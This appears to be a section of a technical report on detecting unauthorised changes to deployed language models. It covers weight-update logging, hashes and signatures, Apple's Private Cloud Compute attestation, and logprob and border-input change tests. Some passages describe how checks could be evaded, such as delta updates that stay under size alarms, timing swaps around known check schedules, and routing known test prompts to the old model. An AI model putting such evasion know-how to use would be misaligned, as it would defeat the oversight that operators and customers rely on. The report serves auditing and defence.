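SGLang controls access to its adapter commands more safely than vLLM does. The server refuses these commands if the operator hasn't set an administrator key, and the ordinary key doesn't unlock them, according to SGLang's adapter documentation. In vLLM, once runtime loading is on, anyone with a key to query the model can also load an adapter, unless something in front of the server blocks the command. However, SGLang-Omni's administrator commands need no authentication by default, according to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*.

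vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a gateway that passes on only approved kinds of request and can log them. The gateway's log may still miss weight updates. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* for Dynamo, software that coordinates many inference servers, tells engineers to send updates directly to the individual server. The operator therefore needs logs from every server as well as from the gateway.

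An endpoint that serves one approved model needs none of these settings. An operator that finds one switched on should ask why, though a team may just have reused a configuration from a research project.

### Events worth logging

| Event | What to record | Routes it could reveal | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-update command | Caller, time, size, hash of the new weights | 2, and 1 if the trainer uses the same commands | Approved release, research on the wrong server |
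| Adapter load | Caller, name, path, hash | 1 and 2 | A customer's own adapter |
| Checkpoint write | Program, path, file size | 1 on the serving machines; 2 and 3 on the training machines | Backup, download of a new release |
| New connection to a training machine | Both addresses, program, bytes in each direction | 2 and 3 | Monitoring, shared storage |
| Prompts copied to a new store | Reader, destination, number of requests, consent settings | 2 and 3 | Debugging, abuse detection |

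File and transfer sizes help identify what moved, but an alarm triggered only by a transfer of the full 16 GB of the 8-billion-parameter model would be easy to avoid. THUDM's *Delta Weight Sync* describes a method that compares the new weights with the previous ones and sends only the values that differ. If 2% of the values changed, and each took two bytes, plus four for its position, the update would be about 1 GB.

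Both programs can also attach a version label to the weights, and SGLang can report which label applied to each token of an answer. This would help the operator find the affected answers after an incident. But the label is only text supplied by whoever made the update. Both programs have a command that changes the label without changing the weights, and in SGLang a caller can replace the weights without giving a new label.

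A passing health check does not prove that a server is using the intended weights. vLLM's documentation warns that after a failed update the model may be only partly reloaded while the server still reports that it is healthy.

Command logs can miss route 1, training on the serving GPUs, because a trainer built into the serving software could write to the weights in GPU memory without sending any command. To catch that, the operator has to check the weights directly.

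### Hashes and signatures

The hashes that protect WorkloadTruth's log can also identify model files. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not whether the difference is one rounding error or a new model.

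A model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file, including weights, configuration and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). The publisher signs the whole list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the list is genuine, hash their own copy of the files and compare the results with the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, reports that NVIDIA's and Kaggle's model libraries have adopted the format.

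Anyone who steals a long-lived private key could sign anything with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes certificates that last just long enough to sign one model and that name the person or program that requested them. A public log records each signature, so a company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name, but only if someone at the company compares the log with the planned releases.

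The operator needs an approval record separate from the model's signature, because a valid signature doesn't show that anyone approved the model. Sigstore's developers want training software to sign every model automatically when it saves one, and an unapproved fine-tuning run on the company's own training system would then also get a valid signature. The approval record should give the hash, the endpoint, the dates and the person who agreed. It should also cover the draft model, any adapters and the system prompt, since edits to the prompt alone changed Grok's behaviour in 2025.

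### An invented day

Suppose an operator approves release 118 of its 8-billion-parameter model. Before using it, the operator loads the release on a trusted machine and hashes the weights both on disk and in GPU memory. One of the endpoint's servers then produces these records:

| Time | Record | Matching approval |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Server starts; file hash 7c1e…, memory hash 41d0… | Release 118 |
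| 11:30 | Adapter load, hash e02b… | A customer's adapter |
| 13:52 | First connection from a machine in the training cluster | None |
| 14:05 | Weight update of 16 GB; label still "release 118" | None |
| 14:06 | Memory hash b93a… | None |
| 14:06 | File hash 7c1e… | Release 118 |

The unmatched update raises an alarm at 14:05, and a minute later the memory hash shows that the weights have changed. The operator stops sending requests to the server at 14:07. An engineer copies the unknown weights and the logs before restarting the server, because GPU memory may hold the only copy of those weights. After the restart, the memory hash is 41d0… again.

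The alarm could still have an innocent explanation. A researcher may have sent an experiment to the wrong address, or a manager may have approved release 119 without recording it. The engineer checks what data the training job read. If it used only a public dataset, the update was unauthorised but did not involve live traffic. If it read 40,000 of the endpoint's conversations since Monday, and nobody approved that use, the operator has found unauthorised training on route 2.

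### Why hashing the file is not enough

The file hash stayed correct all afternoon because the update did not change the file. In an official vLLM example, the server starts with dummy weights and produces nonsense, then receives the real weights over the network and produces normal text. Checking the model file on the server's disk would not have shown which weights the server was using at either stage.

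Even restarting the server may not reload the weights from the file. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* describes a separate program that keeps the weights in GPU memory and passes them to the restarted server, cutting the loading time from 495 seconds to 0.63. If someone had altered the copy in memory, the restarted server would use the altered weights. To replace them, the operator would also have to restart the program that holds the copy and load the weights from the approved file.

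Hashing the weights in memory solves this but is harder. Serving software often converts weights after loading them, for example by rearranging them for a particular GPU, so the memory hash won't match the file hash. The operator in the example therefore made a reference hash on a trusted machine, which must use the same software and settings and divide the model between GPUs in the same way. The comparison itself is practical. zhaochenyang20, in *[Feature] Refactor Refit Unit Tests with SHA256 Verification*, proposes SHA-256 checks in SGLang's tests to confirm that weights in memory match their source bit for bit after an update. These checks are meant to catch faulty transfers, not people hiding a change.

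The check also has to cover everything that affects the answers. An adapter loaded into memory alongside the original weights can change the answers without changing the hash of those weights.

If the operator checks once an hour at a random moment, a ten-minute swap has about a one-in-six chance of detection. Over ten swaps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. Someone who knows the schedule could avoid every check, so the operator should also check after each update command.

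As with GPU counters, none of this helps if the person hiding the change controls the server and can make it report the approved hash.

### Finding copied traffic

Collecting traffic for another model (route 3) would leave every hash in the example matching all day. The only evidence of this is in the records of who read the requests and where copies went.

All the text from the 512-GPU endpoint in the accounting example comes to less than 1 MB a second, so a copy of 1% of it would add up to only 0.8 GB a day. An alarm based on volume would probably miss that, so a new destination for the data or a new reader of it is a better sign of copying.

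If the operator already keeps conversations for debugging, a researcher can copy them from storage without changing the endpoint's network traffic. The operator therefore has to log each read from that store, including the reader's identity, the stated purpose and which users' data the job requested. It can then compare these records with each user's consent settings.

Someone with access to the internal network might also collect data without opening the store. According to vLLM's security documentation, traffic between servers is unencrypted by default, including transfers of the KV cache, which the server computes from users' prompts. Encryption and a separate network would help more than another log, because a program that only listens to traffic leaves no log entry on the servers.

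### Private Cloud Compute

Operators' logs are of limited use to customers, who have to trust that the logs are complete. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), announced in June 2024, answers requests from Apple devices when the task is too large for the device. Apple designed it so that outsiders could check more for themselves.

The protection starts before the device sends anything:

1. Apple publishes the software image for every production release and adds the release to a public log. It can't later remove the entry without detection.
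2. A PCC server measures its software by hashing it, and its hardware signs the result. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. The user's device checks the statement and looks for a matching release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the key to its request so that only servers with a matching release can read it.

*11th June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. Apple's text, reposted in a ComputerBase forum, explains the encryption in the last step. If an engineer started a server with an unlisted training program, devices would not give the server a key, so it could not read their requests.

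Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access for Apple staff, even during an outage, and any way to add software to a running server to widen that access. It requires that an attacker be unable to target a particular user's data without attempting a broad compromise of the system. Otherwise, an attacker could alter one server and steer a chosen user's requests to it.

PCC is also meant to use data only to answer the request and not keep it afterwards, according to an automatically generated summary of Apple's security guide from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This is the part most relevant to route 3. The promise is stronger than one in an ordinary privacy policy because researchers can examine the published software for code that stores or sends out requests.

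Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download a release, check that the log is consistent and run the software in a virtual machine on a Mac. They can also modify the software to see how it behaves. But for inference, the tools provide demonstration models, so running one doesn't show how the production model behaves.

Soon after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits raised a related doubt in *PCC* (2024), citing the cryptographer Matthew Green's point that it was unclear how much of the machine-learning code Apple would release for audit. Researchers can now get the binaries through Apple's tools, which partly resolves this, but a binary is much harder to audit than source code. Trail of Bits also describes its own attack, Sleepy Pickle, which changes a model's weights as the server loads them. Checking the weights file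 alone would not be enough against such an attack, and the measurement would also have to include the code that loads the file.

### The same design on Google's servers

Apple has since extended PCC to Google Cloud, where Apple does not own the buildings or machines. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the newer system uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Apple also requires that outsiders be able to verify all of the system's software, from firmware to application code.

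| | PCC on Apple's hardware | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Apple | Google |
| Root of the attestation | Apple's own security hardware | At least two independent vendors, for components that could leak user data |
| Additional public or checkable record | Log of software releases | Append-only ledger of the Google hardware in use |

The second root of trust is useful because an attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it. If one vendor's key leaked, an attacker could sign a false statement about a machine's software, but they would still need to defeat the other vendor's check. A genuine chip can also produce a valid attestation after a thief has moved it to a laboratory, so the hardware ledger lets Apple exclude machines that don't belong to the service.

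This version is a better example for most AI companies to follow than the original, because they rent hardware instead of designing it. It still depends on chip makers and takes a great deal of engineering. In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif says that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version. Sharif is proposing a standard to fill that gap and so has an interest in stressing it, but PCC does have the gap, because its attestation describes the server and not the individual answer.

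### What attestation proves

An attestation proves that a machine with a particular hardware key started particular software, provided the hardware is sound and nobody has stolen the key. Whether it proves anything about the weights depends on what the machine measured.

Suppose a server attests that it is running an unmodified copy of vLLM. If development mode is on, someone can send it new weights, and the attestation will stay the same because the code hasn't changed. To prove which weights it serves, the server would have to include the weights' hash in the measurement and have no way to replace the weights. Alternatively, the measured software could accept only weights whose hashes appear in a public log. The measurement must also cover settings such as development mode.

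Attestation also does not show that the right person approved the software or that it works properly. If xAI had attested the code behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the attestation would have been valid. It would also be valid for a published release that openly contains a training program. Outsiders could object to the program, but only if someone inspected the release and found it, and a device that checks only whether the release is listed would keep sending requests.

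### What it costs to update often

PCC's approach suits software that changes every few weeks. At Composer's pace of up to 144 checkpoints a month, a server would need a restart, new measurements and a new log entry as often as every five hours. LMSYS reports that a full start of its trillion-parameter model takes 8.8 minutes without the fast-recovery method. Restarting every five hours would therefore use about 3% of capacity, before counting attestation.

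An operator could avoid the restarts by attesting a small loading program that checks each checkpoint's signature and writes its hash to the public log before putting it into service. The hashes take almost no space, but an auditor can't run tests on a hash, so the operator would also need to keep the weights. Storing 144 checkpoints of a 1 TB model takes 144 TB, which costs about $2,900 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte. This is small next to the GPU bill, though it grows if the operator keeps every month's checkpoints for years.

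Review would take more resources than storage. Outside researchers can study a loading program that changes twice a year, but they would have to rely on the tests in the operator's release procedure to check the weights.

A company that trains on live traffic also can't adopt PCC's rule against keeping requests, because it needs them for training. It could instead publish and attest the software that decides which requests reach the trainer. Customers who refused permission could then check that the published software excludes their data, though they would still have to trust the company's record of who refused.

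## Detecting model changes from an endpoint's answers

Anyone who can use an endpoint can test it for changes by asking the same question repeatedly, because a change to the weights usually changes the probabilities of the possible answers. This is useful to customers, who can't read the operator's logs and have few services to choose from that offer attestation. The operator's own audit team can use the same test to check that the service customers get matches the server records.

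### Why logprobs vary when nothing has changed

Some endpoints return logprobs for the most likely tokens along with each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got logprobs from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Their method, logprob tracking, is to send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the logprobs. Longer prompts worked only slightly better.

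An unchanged model still returns slightly different logprobs each time because of rounding. GPU software adds up numbers in an order that can depend on the size of the batch, and therefore on other users' traffic, and a different order gives a slightly different total. Successive requests may also reach different kinds of GPU or different software versions. The random choice of token does not contribute, because the server calculates the probabilities before it chooses. Over two weeks in August 2025, GPT-4.1's logprobs for the reply to "x" fluctuated around steady averages.

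### The test, worked with two tokens

The tester collects a set of replies before and after a possible change, and averages each token's logprob in each set. The test statistic, S, is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and k is the number of different tokens that appear in either set. Endpoints return only the most likely tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. For each reply that lacks the token, the tester uses the lowest logprob in that reply, since the token's own logprob can't be higher.

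Suppose the average log-probability of one token falls from −0.50 to −0.53 and that of another rises from −1.20 to −1.12. The absolute differences are 0.03 and 0.08, so their mean, S, is 0.055. The first token's probability has fallen from 60.7% to 58.9%, and the second's has risen from 30.1% to 32.6%. A tester who could only count answers would need roughly 12,000 answers from before the change and 12,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the first token's drop.

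To interpret an S of 0.055, the tester needs to know how much the endpoint's replies normally vary. That value is within normal variation if two sets of replies from the same unchanged model often differ by 0.06, but it is strong evidence of a change if they hardly ever differ by more than 0.005.

A permutation test estimates the normal variation from the replies themselves. The tester pools, say, ten old and ten new replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. After 1,000 random splits, the p-value is the share with an S at least as large as the original. If the original S was 0.055 and four splits reached it, the p-value is 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the old and new replies.

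A low p-value shows that the two sets differ, but the reason may be trivial. If the old replies came from a quiet night and the new ones from a busy morning, different batch sizes could cause the difference. It's safer to compare whole days, or the same hours on different days.

### How small a change the test can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 versions. Some versions had 1 to 512 steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning, with one conversation per step. Others had some of their weights removed, or random noise added to every weight. To imitate a busy server, the researchers mixed the test prompts with other requests.

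The methods were compared by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a comparison between the original model and an altered one than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
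| MMLU-ALG | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing (MET) | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in overall AUC is not conclusive. Logprob tracking had a clearer advantage on small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing, while the algebra questions reached that level with one in 16 missing and MET with half missing. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning.

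The figure of $0.14 a year is a little misleading because, at the GPT-4.1 prices in the paper, it covers only one request an hour. Collecting ten new replies at that rate would take ten hours. Sending ten requests every hour would cost about $1.42 a year, still very little.

LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method, as it was with GPU counters. It changes the weights much less per step than full fine-tuning does. In the smallest model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA. After 256 steps, LoRA had moved them about as far as that single full step, by 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

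Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of directions in which an adapter can move the weights. Their settings probably contributed too. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each step, for both methods, whereas engineers usually choose a higher one for LoRA. An adapter also normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so its first few training steps change the model very little. By step 256, the gap narrowed from a factor of 3,000 to a factor of 250. An adapter trained for thousands of steps on live traffic would probably be easier to detect than those in the benchmark, but we don't have a test of that.

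### Four months of hourly questions

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 replies with the next 24. Because they had no way to know when a model had changed, they raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

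| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years watched | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
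| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Most of these counts are too small to rank the providers. DeepSeek's zero, for instance, comes from about five weeks of watching one endpoint.

The total probably undercounts all changes, because an S of 1.0 is a very large shift. If every token's logprob moved by that much, each probability would rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.055 in the worked example would not have come close to raising an alarm, and a single step of fine-tuning almost certainly would not either. The benchmark's sensitivity and the field study's low risk of false alarms therefore come from different settings of the same method.

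No provider confirmed a specific change. The researchers had asked some of them about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably had a harmless cause. For a model served by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

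Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect such models to be more stable. But roughly four fifths of the endpoints appear to have served open-weight models, so most of the changes would have affected them even if all endpoints were equally likely to change.

### Border inputs: when two answers are nearly tied

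Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

Near-ties are useful because of temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 1, the server draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the leading token more strongly. If two tokens' logprobs differ by d, the odds in favour of the likelier one at temperature T are e^(d/T) to 1.

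Suppose two tokens are tied and training raises the logit of one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its odds become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the other token is almost never chosen. If one token had already been ahead by 2, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature, because that token would be chosen nearly every time before and after training.

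The paper describes this with a signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens, its square simplifies to

p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens and δ is the change in the gap between their logprobs. At a tie, p stays at 0.5, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal vanishes.

Exact ties between the top tokens' scores should be extremely rare, but limited numerical precision rounds nearly equal scores to the same number, and noise from batching can change which token is chosen. An unchanged server may therefore switch between two answers even at a temperature of zero.

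To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose replies don't all start with the same token. If two first tokens are equally likely, three tries will show both of them three quarters of the time. The tester then picks five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record its usual mix of answers. Each later check sends the five prompts three times each, for a total of 15 requests.

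For example, a prompt might get "The" 26 times and "A" 24 times at first. If a later check gets "The" three times, that is weak evidence of a change, because when two replies are equally likely, three samples will all match a quarter of the time. If all five prompts gave three identical replies in the same check, and their results were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and the closest other text-only method reached 0.88. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 for a single step of full fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks cost $2.20 a year with B3IT and $67 with the other text-only method. Each B3IT check uses 15 requests, so the fair comparison is with the $1.42 for ten logprob requests an hour, which means B3IT and the logprob method cost about the same.

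### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 91. They had chosen cheap endpoints, so the share may be different for the most expensive models. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer, so the researchers couldn't see the first token.

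The monitoring trial checked an earlier, smaller set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if an endpoint's answers had stayed close to their usual mix for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this rule, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. This is nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules.

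One of the eight changes has a documented cause. According to its public changelog, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters, on 29 January 2026. Two other changes, affecting endpoints for DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other providers, may have been similar swaps.

A tester usually has to find new border inputs after a model changes. Being a border input on one endpoint multiplied an input's odds of being one on another endpoint by 2.4 when both ran the same model, but by only 1.07 when they ran different models.

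### What an alarm leaves open

These tests can't show what caused a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar monitor raised an alarm about Kimi K2 on the provider Parasail in December 2025, and that Parasail confirmed it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Unapproved training could have set off the same alarm.

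The Stability Monitor system sends 800 short requests in each round and compares the answers with a fixed baseline. In controlled tests, it immediately detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and weights stored with fewer bits. It raised the same kind of alarm for all four. It took 18 rounds to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Some endpoints vary too much for this kind of monitoring. When Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2, DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm in nearly every round in November 2025, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. An alarm caused by an unapproved update at DeepInfra would not have stood out from the rest.

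Detecting model changes is harder for outsiders because operators choose their own temperature, hidden system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a tester who compares an endpoint with a single reference copy can mistake these choices for a different model. The tester also has to use the same service as the people whose answers are being checked. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly Grok 4 endorsed a pseudo-scientific text. Within two weeks in October 2025, the average score on Grok's website rose from 33 to 71, while the API's average stayed at 24.8, so a customer who tested only the API would have missed the change.

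A change may also affect only some requests, a problem that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If 1% of requests go to an altered model, there is a 21% chance that at least one of 24 hourly questions reaches it, and one unusual reply in 24 would barely move the average. An operator with many servers could face this problem if someone loaded new weights on just one of them. The operator can avoid it by sending the question to each server separately.

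An engineer who knows that the test prompt is "x" could hide a new model by sending every "x" request to the old one. Testers should therefore vary their prompts and keep them private. Operators can also block one-token checks, intentionally or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made these checks impossible there.

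### Matching alarms to the release log

An operator can narrow down the cause by comparing the time of each alarm with its release log and its other records.

| Cause | Would the answers change? | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved new weights | Usually | A matching entry in the release log |
| Unapproved weights or adapter (routes 1 and 2) | Usually, once the endpoint uses them | A weight update or memory hash with no approval |
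| New serving software or GPUs | Often slightly | Deployment and maintenance records |
| Edited system prompt | Often, if the test goes through the same prompt | The prompt's edit history |
| New draft model only | No | Log of weight updates |
| Collecting traffic for another model (route 3) | No | Records of who read or copied the requests |

If the records don't explain an alarm, the operator can change one thing at a time on a spare server, for example by loading the approved weights with the current software, settings and hardware, then asking the same question. If the answers return to normal, the weights on the live server were probably the cause. If they don't, the operator can go back to the previous software version and try again.

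As with GPU counters and power meters, false alarms add up over many checks, so the operator needs a rule that keeps them rare. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test with every new observation, using data streams in which nothing had changed. This practice gave a false alarm on 67% of the streams in one dataset and 75% in another. Stability Monitor combines the evidence from successive rounds and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold, much like the day-long test for power readings.

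When a test raises an alarm, customers can usually check it only against public release notes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. Eight published changelogs, but these covered new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Only two companies listed which dated version each general model name currently pointed to. The name deepseek-chat, for example, stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. An alarm with no matching release note is therefore weak evidence that a change was unauthorised.

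Contracts can also limit testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine companies either restricted benchmarking or had broader rules on competing products that could cover it. A customer who plans to test an endpoint regularly should get permission in the contract.

### When approved updates come every few hours

Matching alarms to releases works well for a model that changes every few months, but Cursor's Composer can change every five hours. Each day's 24 hourly replies would then come from about five checkpoints, and an unapproved checkpoint live for five hours would supply about a fifth of them. Even if it shifted the logprobs by 1.0, the daily average would move by only about 0.2.

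Frequent updates also raise the alarm threshold. Suppose S on a stable endpoint averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Twelve standard deviations above the average is only 0.17, so the threshold is the fixed minimum of 1.0. If regular updates raise the average to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 0.1, the threshold rises to 1.5.

If a model learns a little from each day's traffic, a test that compares only neighbouring days may never detect the change. Suppose S between one day and the next is always 0.02, which is too small to raise an alarm. If the logprobs keep moving in the same direction, the difference from the original baseline will reach 1.0 after 50 days. An operator should therefore keep an old baseline as well as a recent one. On a service with approved updates, though, the old baseline soon becomes useless, because approved training changes the answers too.

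Such an operator would do better to test whether the endpoint matches the checkpoint it is supposed to be running. Before each release, the audit team can load the approved checkpoint on a trusted server and record its logprobs for a few private prompts. After the release, the team sends the same prompts to the live servers and compares the results. An approved update raises no alarm because it changes both sets of logprobs, but weights swapped in after approval would produce logprobs that differ from the reference. As with memory hashes, the trusted server has to match the live ones in software, settings and GPU type.

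Customers can check an open-weight model by running their own copy and comparing its answers with the endpoint's, although they may have to guess the operator's settings. They can't do this for a closed model. If the operator announces a new version every few hours, customers' tests will mostly confirm that the model keeps changing.

Even comparing the endpoint with the operator's reference copy won't detect unapproved training that happened before the release. If an engineer added conversations to the training data that users had not agreed to share, and the checkpoint then passed its tests and was approved, the reference copy and the live endpoint would have the same weights and give the same answers. Only the training records could show which conversations the engineer used.
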